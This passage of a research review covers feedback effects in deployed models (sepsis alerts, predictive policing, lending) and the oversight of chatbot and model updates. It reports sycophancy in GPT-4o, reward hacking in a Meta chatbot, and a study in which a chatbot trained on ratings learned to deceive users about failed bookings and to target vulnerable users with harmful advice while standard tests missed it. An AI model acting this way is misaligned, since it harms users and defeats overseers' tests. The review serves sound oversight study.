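They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after release has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Steady calibration in a monitoring report, which most reviewers would welcome, may therefore mean that the model is useless.

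### Evidence from hospitals

The evidence on retraining comes from simulations, but some field studies have measured patient outcomes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises two on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one, which covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert from the TREWS system within three hours. The study did not randomise response times, so staff who responded faster may also have given better care in other ways.

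The other study checked a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this might partly reflect successful treatment. That could explain some of the shortfall but probably not most of it, because for the true sensitivity to have been 80%, treatment would have had to prevent about 88% of the cases the model correctly flagged.

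Randomised trials avoid this ambiguity because they can measure an early warning system's benefit without anyone deciding which alerts were correct. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports that in the CONCERN trial, which randomised groups of patients instead of individuals, a system based on nurses' records reduced mortality by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%.

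### Predictive policing

Police records depend on where officers go as well as on where crime happens. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts where crime will occur the next day. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

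The bias described so far came from the original data. Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas grew steadily. Because the 20% was an assumption, the experiment shows how the feedback loop works but does not measure its strength in Oakland.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

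If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets nearly every patrol. Each ball brings in new balls of its own colour, and B's balls do so slightly faster, like money at a higher rate of compound interest.

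The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. With rates this close and an even start, B would need tens of billions of recorded crimes to reach 90% of patrols, if we ignore chance. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or older records count for less. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing 1% of the balls after each round. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

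Crimes that residents report make a large difference because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If residents of the 10% and 11% areas report crime accurately and the police give reports and discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. But residents do not report crime equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá in which areas that reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their real crime rate.

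Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If area A gets 90% of patrols, the system keeps 10% of the crimes found there and 90% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, both areas then add the same number of records on average. The correction discards 82% of the discoveries in this example, and it works only if officers are equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. It would not remove a bias in whom officers stop or arrest once they arrive.

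*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field experiment in Los Angeles in which police received patrol maps from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. However, the algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, which are less exposed to feedback than drug arrests. Both kinds of map were used on different days within the same police divisions, so crimes recorded on one day could influence either map later. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing patrols over several months and cannot reveal a slow feedback loop that affects both.

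Removing the model might not remove the feedback loop either. In Semsar and colleagues' 300-day simulation of Baltimore, traditional hotspot policing had similar feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some cases it was biased towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, so a result from Oakland is a poor guide to another city.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

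A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. If the bank had approved all 1,000, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3%, if the other 400 had all repaid, to 43%, if they had all defaulted.

The bank can count the loans that defaulted, but it can't tell which rejected applicants would have repaid. An overcautious model will therefore look excellent, and retraining it on approved loans provides no evidence to correct its predictions about the people it rejects. Ensign and colleagues point to the same gap in hiring, where an employer sees only the performance of people it hired, and in parole decisions, where nobody can observe whether a prisoner who stays in prison would have reoffended if released.

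Loan terms can also change the outcomes the bank does see. If a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, the extra cost may cause the borrower to default. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that a lender that ignores this effect will misjudge borrowers under its next model if the new predictions differ from the old ones.

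The bank could fill the gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Unlike a hospital that hides alerts, it would offer people something they asked for, although borrowers who default may end up worse off.

### Correcting the figures

If a hospital knows how many cases treatment prevented, it can recover the model's real performance. Ansari and colleagues do this with the model's causal effect, CE, the change it makes to the overall rate of deterioration. In the hospital example CE is −60/1,000, or −0.06. Write D for deterioration and A for an alert:

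precision = P(D | A) − CE / P(A) = 0.10 + 0.06/0.20 = 40%

sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no A) / (P(D) − CE) = 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80%

These are the true figures. The hospital estimates CE by comparing treatment before and after release and multiplying the share of patients treated by the average effect of treatment on them. Errors in that estimate lead to errors in precision and sensitivity. If the hospital believed treatment had prevented 40 cases when it had actually prevented 60, it would calculate a precision of 30% and a sensitivity of 75%.

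The hard part is estimating the effect of treatment. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment works. Correcting for this requires data on everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. Adding treatment as an input to the prediction model can make the problem worse, because the model may associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues' method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

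Adam and colleagues tried the cruder method of excluding from retraining every new patient the model had flagged. In their simulation, this came closest to removing exactly the false records. But the model can then learn about high-risk patients only from old data, which go out of date.

A separate error arises when monitoring stops too early. If treatment delays deterioration by a week and the hospital stops counting after five days, it records the case as prevented when it was only postponed. A bank that retrains monthly on loans that take years to fail has the same problem. Waiting longer gives more complete records, but the model may no longer be in use by then.

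### Withholding a model that may help

A randomised holdout avoids most of these assumptions. The hospital hides the alert for a random sample of flagged patients and sees what happens to them under ordinary care. However, estimating precision to within five percentage points would require hiding about 370 alerts, and about 110 of those patients would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it.

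It takes far fewer people to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive the minimum number for each of two randomly assigned groups:

N = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

Here *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. N is 16 for rates of 40% and 10%, and about 1,880 for rates of 12% and 10%. These numbers give about an even chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance needs roughly twice as many. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way, so it could miss a model that helps one group and harms another.

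Ansari and colleagues consider holdouts hardest to justify once a model is part of standard care. The objection is much weaker before anyone knows whether the model helps, because patients in the holdout group may be better off, as the radiotherapy patients would have been. This favours randomising at release. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to only some care-givers, chosen at random, which also avoids showing one doctor inconsistent alerts for similar patients. But a trial at release covers only the first checkpoint, which monthly retraining would soon replace.

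Two other methods withhold less. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the model makes predictions on current patients but staff don't see them, so it cannot alter the outcomes. This gives a clean baseline for a first model, but a less clean one for a replacement, because the existing model's alerts are still changing care. A hospital can also compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who are nearly alike except that only one group triggers alerts. No one loses access to the model, but the result may not apply to patients far from the threshold.

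### What monitoring has to record

Vaid, in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also find recorded predictions essential, but prove that they are not enough on their own. If a fixed model always gives similar patients the same score, the records may not separate the effect of the score from the effect of the patients' condition, so monitoring needs several kinds of record.

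| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each prediction, the checkpoint that made it, and whether anyone saw it | Separating affected from unaffected cases, and one version from another |
| The action taken, when, and the information behind it | Estimating how many outcomes the action prevented or caused |
| The probability of each alert, patrol or approval, including any random assignment | Correcting for cases that the model made more or less likely to appear |
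| The outcome and its date, or the reason there is none | Keeping refused applicants and unfinished cases from counting as successes or failures |
| Treatment and outcome rates before release and in any holdout group | Judging whether people are better off with the model |

A hospital that recorded only predictions and outcomes would see precision fall from 40% to 10% but could not tell whether its model had failed or had saved 60 people. Before release, the hospital has to set up a way to record who saw each alert and what they would have done without it, because staff cannot reliably reconstruct this months later.

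## What goes wrong when user approval trains a chatbot?

Chatbot developers rarely find out whether a chatbot's advice was good, so they often rely on whether users approved of it. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or endorses their beliefs when it should correct them. If a test measures approval, this flattery will raise the model's score and look like an improvement. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, after a full review, and withdrew it within days.

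### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

At the time, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff separately tested many small training changes, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. During training, several reward signals scored the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

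The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

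*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users with over-the-top language and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could settle the disagreement, and it followed the users' preference and released HH.

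The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that the model flattered them absurdly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back the release, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March and one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore left users with a milder form of the same problem. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with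 ChatGPT, three of whom died, but they don't tie these cases to a particular version.

### Which safeguard failed?

| Safeguard | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ability and behaviour on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | No reason found to stop the launch |
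| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Slightly off |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Good |
| Monitoring after release | Early use, internal signals and user feedback | Found the fault within two days |

Every stage of lifecycle oversight was in place, and a longer review using the same tests would probably have led to the same decision. The A/B tests failed because they measured user approval, which training had just rewarded. If an update lowers approval by two points by making answers less useful, but raises it by five by making them more flattering, the test will correctly show a gain of three points. Adding more users narrows the margin of error and makes the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

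The A/B tests also contributed to the problem. OpenAI compared several candidates and released the one that users liked best, so flattery was favored in training and again when OpenAI chose which version to release. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in their simulated news recommender, where selecting the best performers amplified a shift in users' interests.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest miss was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its human testers. The testers were the only people in the review whose judgement didn't depend on a fixed set of prompts or on users' approval. But their warning was vague, and OpenAI says some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. A specific test for sycophancy would have given them firmer evidence. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged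 sycophancy.

Monitoring worked partly because the fault was so obvious. Users also complained in words, which can explain a problem in ways a thumbs-down can't. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes ChatGPT users who attributed the flattery to training on human preferences, or to a business decision to increase engagement. Even so, the whole user base had the update for two days before OpenAI acted. In that time, a developer with a five-hour cycle like Cursor's would release nine or ten more checkpoints, and could train each of them on users' reactions to a sycophantic model.

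### What people reward

Two experiments show why approval is a poor guide to the quality of advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

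The researchers then gave 2,405 people either sycophantic or critical replies about a personal conflict. The sycophantic replies made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but return visits may measure that no better than ratings do, since flattery increases both. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so a tactful reply between the two might have been as popular as flattery.

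Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model that differed only in their system prompts. They measured how accurate each version's answers remained when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy first, 59.6% for one with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to agree. About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss policy and half to improve their emails. These participants rated the most accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the version with no special instructions and the one told to agree, although the latter had been 51 points less accurate. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The final emails were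 about equally good whichever version people used, so lower accuracy under pressure did not harm every task.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

A small bias in people's ratings can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for an ideal training process that raises a reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point:

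π<sub>β</sub>(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>β*r*(*x*, *y*)</sup> / *Z*

π<sub>base</sub> is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every agreeing answer earns δ more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>βδ</sup>.

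Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time when users state a false belief, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one 55% of the time. Under the usual method for turning comparisons into rewards, δ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. After training, the model agrees 23% of the time if β is 1, 41% if β is 5 and 65% if β is 10. It also reaches 65% after ten rounds of retraining with β at 1, if each round starts from the previous checkpoint and the raters don't change.

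Other reward signals can offset the push towards agreement. If a correctness signal rewards correcting the user by 0.3 more than agreeing, and user ratings reward agreeing by 0.2 more than correcting, the combined reward favours correction by 0.1. Doubling the weight on the ratings raises their contribution to 0.4, so the combined reward favours agreement by 0.1. OpenAI's explanation that new signals diluted a primary one is therefore plausible, even if each signal looked sensible by itself.

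Training on user approval amplifies a model's existing tendency toward sycophancy. Evidence is divided on where that tendency comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any feedback training and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models.

How far people's ratings favour agreement is also disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta, examined three large sets of human comparisons. Ties were common, but where the two answers differed in how agreeable they were, people preferred the more agreeable one 52% to 59% of the time, and often the user was right. The results varied with who did the rating. When a user made an unjustifiable moral claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot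 Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It had a disadvantage of 2.3 points in a set collected from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena more closely resembles thumbs-up ratings, so this evidence weakens the case against paid annotators more than the case against user approval.

### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot on real users' reactions. Users could attach a heart to an answer, and did so for about one in a thousand. Meta trained a small model to predict which answers would get a heart, and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

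| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The A/B test covered at least a million prompts for each version. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who was still typing. This is reward hacking, like Composer's unnecessary questions. Han and colleagues report a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% was the one whose helpfulness fell 16%. The milder version is a more reasonable compromise.

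Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted heart rate to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten to earn hearts, and a score that accurately measures ordinary models can be a poor measure of a model trained to raise it. Here the version with the most goodbyes would have scored highest, and even a perfect prediction of hearts would not have shown that helpfulness had fallen. They recognise the danger and want separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety alongside the predicted heart rate.

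### Harm aimed at a small group

The flattery described so far affected every user, which made it easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on ratings can also produce a model that treats most people well and harms a few. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, these simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

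At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful answers in some situations. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use in therapy-style conversations. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded, because they rated the conversation before they could find out.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users gameable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from these users. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

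| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data | Harm fell little, but scores on safety benchmarks improved |
| Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training | Harm often fell, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking people out of booking |
| Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity | Often no change, and none at all with 2% gameable users |

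The first result is the most worrying for a regulator, because the safeguard improved the model's apparent safety more than its actual safety. A language model judge did recognise the more blatant harm when it read conversations like those used in training. Normally only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

No real people took part, and the background text made the gameable users unusually easy to spot, although Williams and colleagues report that the exact cues did not matter. The experiment shows that ordinary thumbs-up training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in deployed chatbots or what share of real users would reward harmful advice.

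### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to how it reviews updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B results are good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testers have more influence over the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
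- OpenAI announces small updates as well as large ones, and lists their known limitations.

It also promised broader offline tests, better A/B experiments and more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's personality.

OpenAI went further with its next main model and trained it against sycophancy, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI does not specify whether the same grader was used in training and testing. If it was, this result has the same weakness as the April A/B test. Early measurements on real conversations are better evidence because users supplied the prompts. Sycophancy was 69% lower in conversations with free users and 75% lower in those with paying users.

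A single test can also miss much of the problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two published tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test of agreement about facts and the least sycophantic on the test of how models respond to people's personal problems.

A company can remove approval from the reward signal and still train for it, if staff keep adjusting the model until usage rises. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end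 of the year.

### When user feedback is reliable

The case for user feedback is that people use chatbots in ways developers don't expect. OpenAI admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so its tests did not cover that use well. Within a weekend, users exposed a fault that those tests had missed. Han and colleagues add that paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines, which may not match what users need.

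User feedback is most reliable when people can soon see whether an answer worked. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices working on a technical problem, found that participants felt they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot. Programmers have a similar check on flattery because they can see whether their code runs. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has no such check, and a traveller who rates a booking before reaching the airport doesn't yet know whether it worked.

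Complaints are also safer to use than praise. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and staff can read the conversation to find out what. Developers can use such conversations to identify which situations matter, turn them into tests, and have someone other than the users judge the answers, which avoids rewarding approval. OpenAI now tests models on prompts that resemble difficult examples from real use. It also consulted more than 170 experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress in conversations about mental health.

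Developers who train on user approval need at least one measure of quality that is not part of the reward, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. They also have to limit how they use it, because selecting checkpoints by their scores makes the scores less reliable. Rejecting a checkpoint that falls below a fixed standard has little of this effect, but releasing the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints has much more. A developer that does this every week is in effect training on its own test.

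## Can many acceptable updates add up to an unacceptable model?

A developer who rejects every checkpoint that fails a test can still end up with a bad model. Tests are sometimes wrong, so a long series of them will eventually pass an update that should have failed. A test that compares each version only with the previous one can also allow a small loss every time, and these losses add up.

### The arithmetic of repeated approval

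Suppose a developer proposes a bad update every week, and its test wrongly passes 5% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad update passes is

1 − (1 − η)<sup>*G*</sup>,

where η is the chance that a single bad update passes and *G* is the number of updates. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use this formula to explain why a test that is reliable once may not be reliable for years. With η = 0.05 and *G* = 52, the chance is 93%.

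Few developers would propose only bad updates. If one in ten updates is bad, the chance falls to 23%. But a five-hour cycle like Cursor's allows 1,752 releases a year, and at that rate the chance is 58% even if only one update in 100 is bad.

A bad checkpoint does limited harm if a good one replaces it five hours later. The risk is greater when each checkpoint starts from the weights of the last, as in Cursor's loop, because a fault can carry over and later updates can add to it. If each weekly update is allowed to score up to 0.1 points below its predecessor, the model can lose 5.2 points in a year without failing a check. Random changes would rarely produce that loss. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.1 points, the typical net change after a year would be about 0.7 points. Losing the full 5.2 points requires a persistent cause, such as a reward for agreeing with users.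 On a five-hour cycle, the same tolerance would permit a loss of 175 points a year, which is more than the entire range of a 100-point scale.

### Which version should be the reference?

Drug regulators already knew this problem. In a non-inferiority trial, a company shows that its new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared with the one approved before it, approved drugs can gradually get worse even though each passed its trial. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

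*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether the same could happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a protocol agreed in advance, an idea that later became the predetermined change control plan. The FDA had not specified a rule for approving each update, so the paper compared several rules in simulations of software that makes yes-or-no diagnoses. An update counted as acceptable if sensitivity or specificity rose and neither fell by more than five points.

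In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of data, so most updates were improvements. The table shows sensitivity.

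| Rule for approving an update | Gradual decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Growing data, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

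When each update was compared with the last version, the model in the first simulation lost seven points, more than the margin for any single update. Comparing updates with the original prevented that loss but did badly in the second simulation, because once the model had improved to about 80%, an update that took it back down to 70% was still no worse than the original. Comparing updates with every approved version worked in both simulations, but with growing data, the model took longer to reach about the same accuracy as under the other rules.

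These results assume that the patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of models change over time, so that a worse model sometimes looked better for a while, even the strictest rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, against 77% for a model that never changed. A model that influences its own data can cause this kind of change. Feng (2020) proposes a partial solution in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. The system learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and it can decline to make a prediction in exchange for a fixed penalty. If the data shift only by a limited amount each round, the average loss stays close to that penalty or below it. This approach suits a diagnostic tool better than a news feed, because a diagnostic tool can pass a case to a doctor.

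Comparing a new version with an old one is fair only if the developer runs both on the same current test cases, because the old version's original score may reflect easier questions. Keeping every approved version available for testing is practical with monthly updates but much less practical with 1,752 updates a year. For a property such as refusing to help with weapons, a fixed minimum score achieves most of what comparison with an old version does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state. This would also keep the reference fixed, but nobody has settled how to measure the distance.

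### Failing to find harm

The wording of the test matters as much as the reference. A developer can release an update unless the test finds statistically significant harm, or release it only if the test rules out harm beyond a set tolerance. With little data, the first rule lets almost any update through, because a small test rarely finds a statistically significant effect.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that improved 31 kinds of task by eight points each but lost 2.2 points on another, where the tolerance was two points. With 512 test examples per task, a rule that approved updates when it found no harm released this one 99.7% of the time. A rule that required evidence that every task was within the tolerance released it 2.6% of the time. One such release would hardly matter, because it exceeded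 the tolerance by only 0.2 points, but if a developer repeated it every week, the losses would soon become noticeable.

Choosing among many candidates creates a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed, at least one got through 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates tested reduced this to 3.0%.

Cursor checks whether a new Composer checkpoint does anything significantly worse than before. If "significantly" has its statistical meaning, Cursor is applying the weaker rule, with the previous version as the reference. The stricter rule can require many test questions. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 2% of questions, a test needs about 124,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update has not lost more than 0.1 points. A tolerance of one point needs only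 about 1,240, but 52 updates could then lose 52 points in total. Applying the one-point tolerance to the total change since a fixed version, rather than to each update, prevents this.

A strict rule can also stop progress. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognising handwritten digits, the procedure kept the current model in every run because there was too little data to certify a replacement.

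### Spreading the risk of error over many tests

A developer can limit the chance of ever approving a bad update by making the tests progressively stricter. As *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out, a guarantee based on a constant error rate per test eventually becomes meaningless, because the permitted errors add up to more than 100%. Sun and colleagues instead fix a total budget *B* and give update number *r* the share

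*B*<sub>*r*</sub> = 6*B* / (π²*r*²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the shares never total more than *B*, however many updates there are. With a budget of 5%, the first update is allowed a 3% chance of wrongly passing, the second 0.8% and the 52nd 0.001%.

Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Detecting the same difference takes about three and a half times as many examples at the 52nd update as at the first, and less than six times as many at the 1,752nd. The larger problem is that each test needs fresh examples. If the first test takes 1,000 examples, testing an update every five hours for a year would take more than eight million.

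Sun and colleagues tested automated data analysts on simulated data with known right answers, so they could easily generate fresh examples. This would be harder for requests for personal advice, where the right answer is more difficult to simulate. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to each analyst. The analysts were supposed to report false positives at most 5% of the time. Without the budgeted test, that rate reached 9.8% for an analyst of drug studies and 18.3% for one that judged product changes. With the test, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with ideal choices of update.

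Reusing test questions is cheaper, but a developer who sees the results gradually fits the model to those questions. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe a way to limit this by reporting only rounded results, which reveal less, and correcting for the number of updates. The standard correction is too cautious when updates are similar, so the team developed versions that account for the similarity.

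Other budgets are less strict. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) suggests controlling the share of conclusions that are wrong instead of the chance of any mistake. A 5% limit could still allow 50 bad updates in 1,000 approvals. Feng, Emerson and Simon's rule limits errors within a moving window of 15 rounds, after which the developer gets the budget back. They concede that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. This supports keeping some of the stages that critics of lifecycle oversight want to abandon.

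### How further training erodes safety training

The statistics above apply to any model, but language models are particularly prone to drift in one direction, because training them on new tasks tends to weaken their earlier safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews early evidence that this happens even with harmless data. In one case, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on school mathematics problems compromised the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model.

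Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained the same model on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples each. After each round, they calculated a safety score from its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its lack of bias.

| Method | Before | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
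| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Over the first three rounds, the unprotected model's score on the subjects themselves rose from 38.2 to 62.7, so a developer who tested only for skill would have seen a clear improvement.

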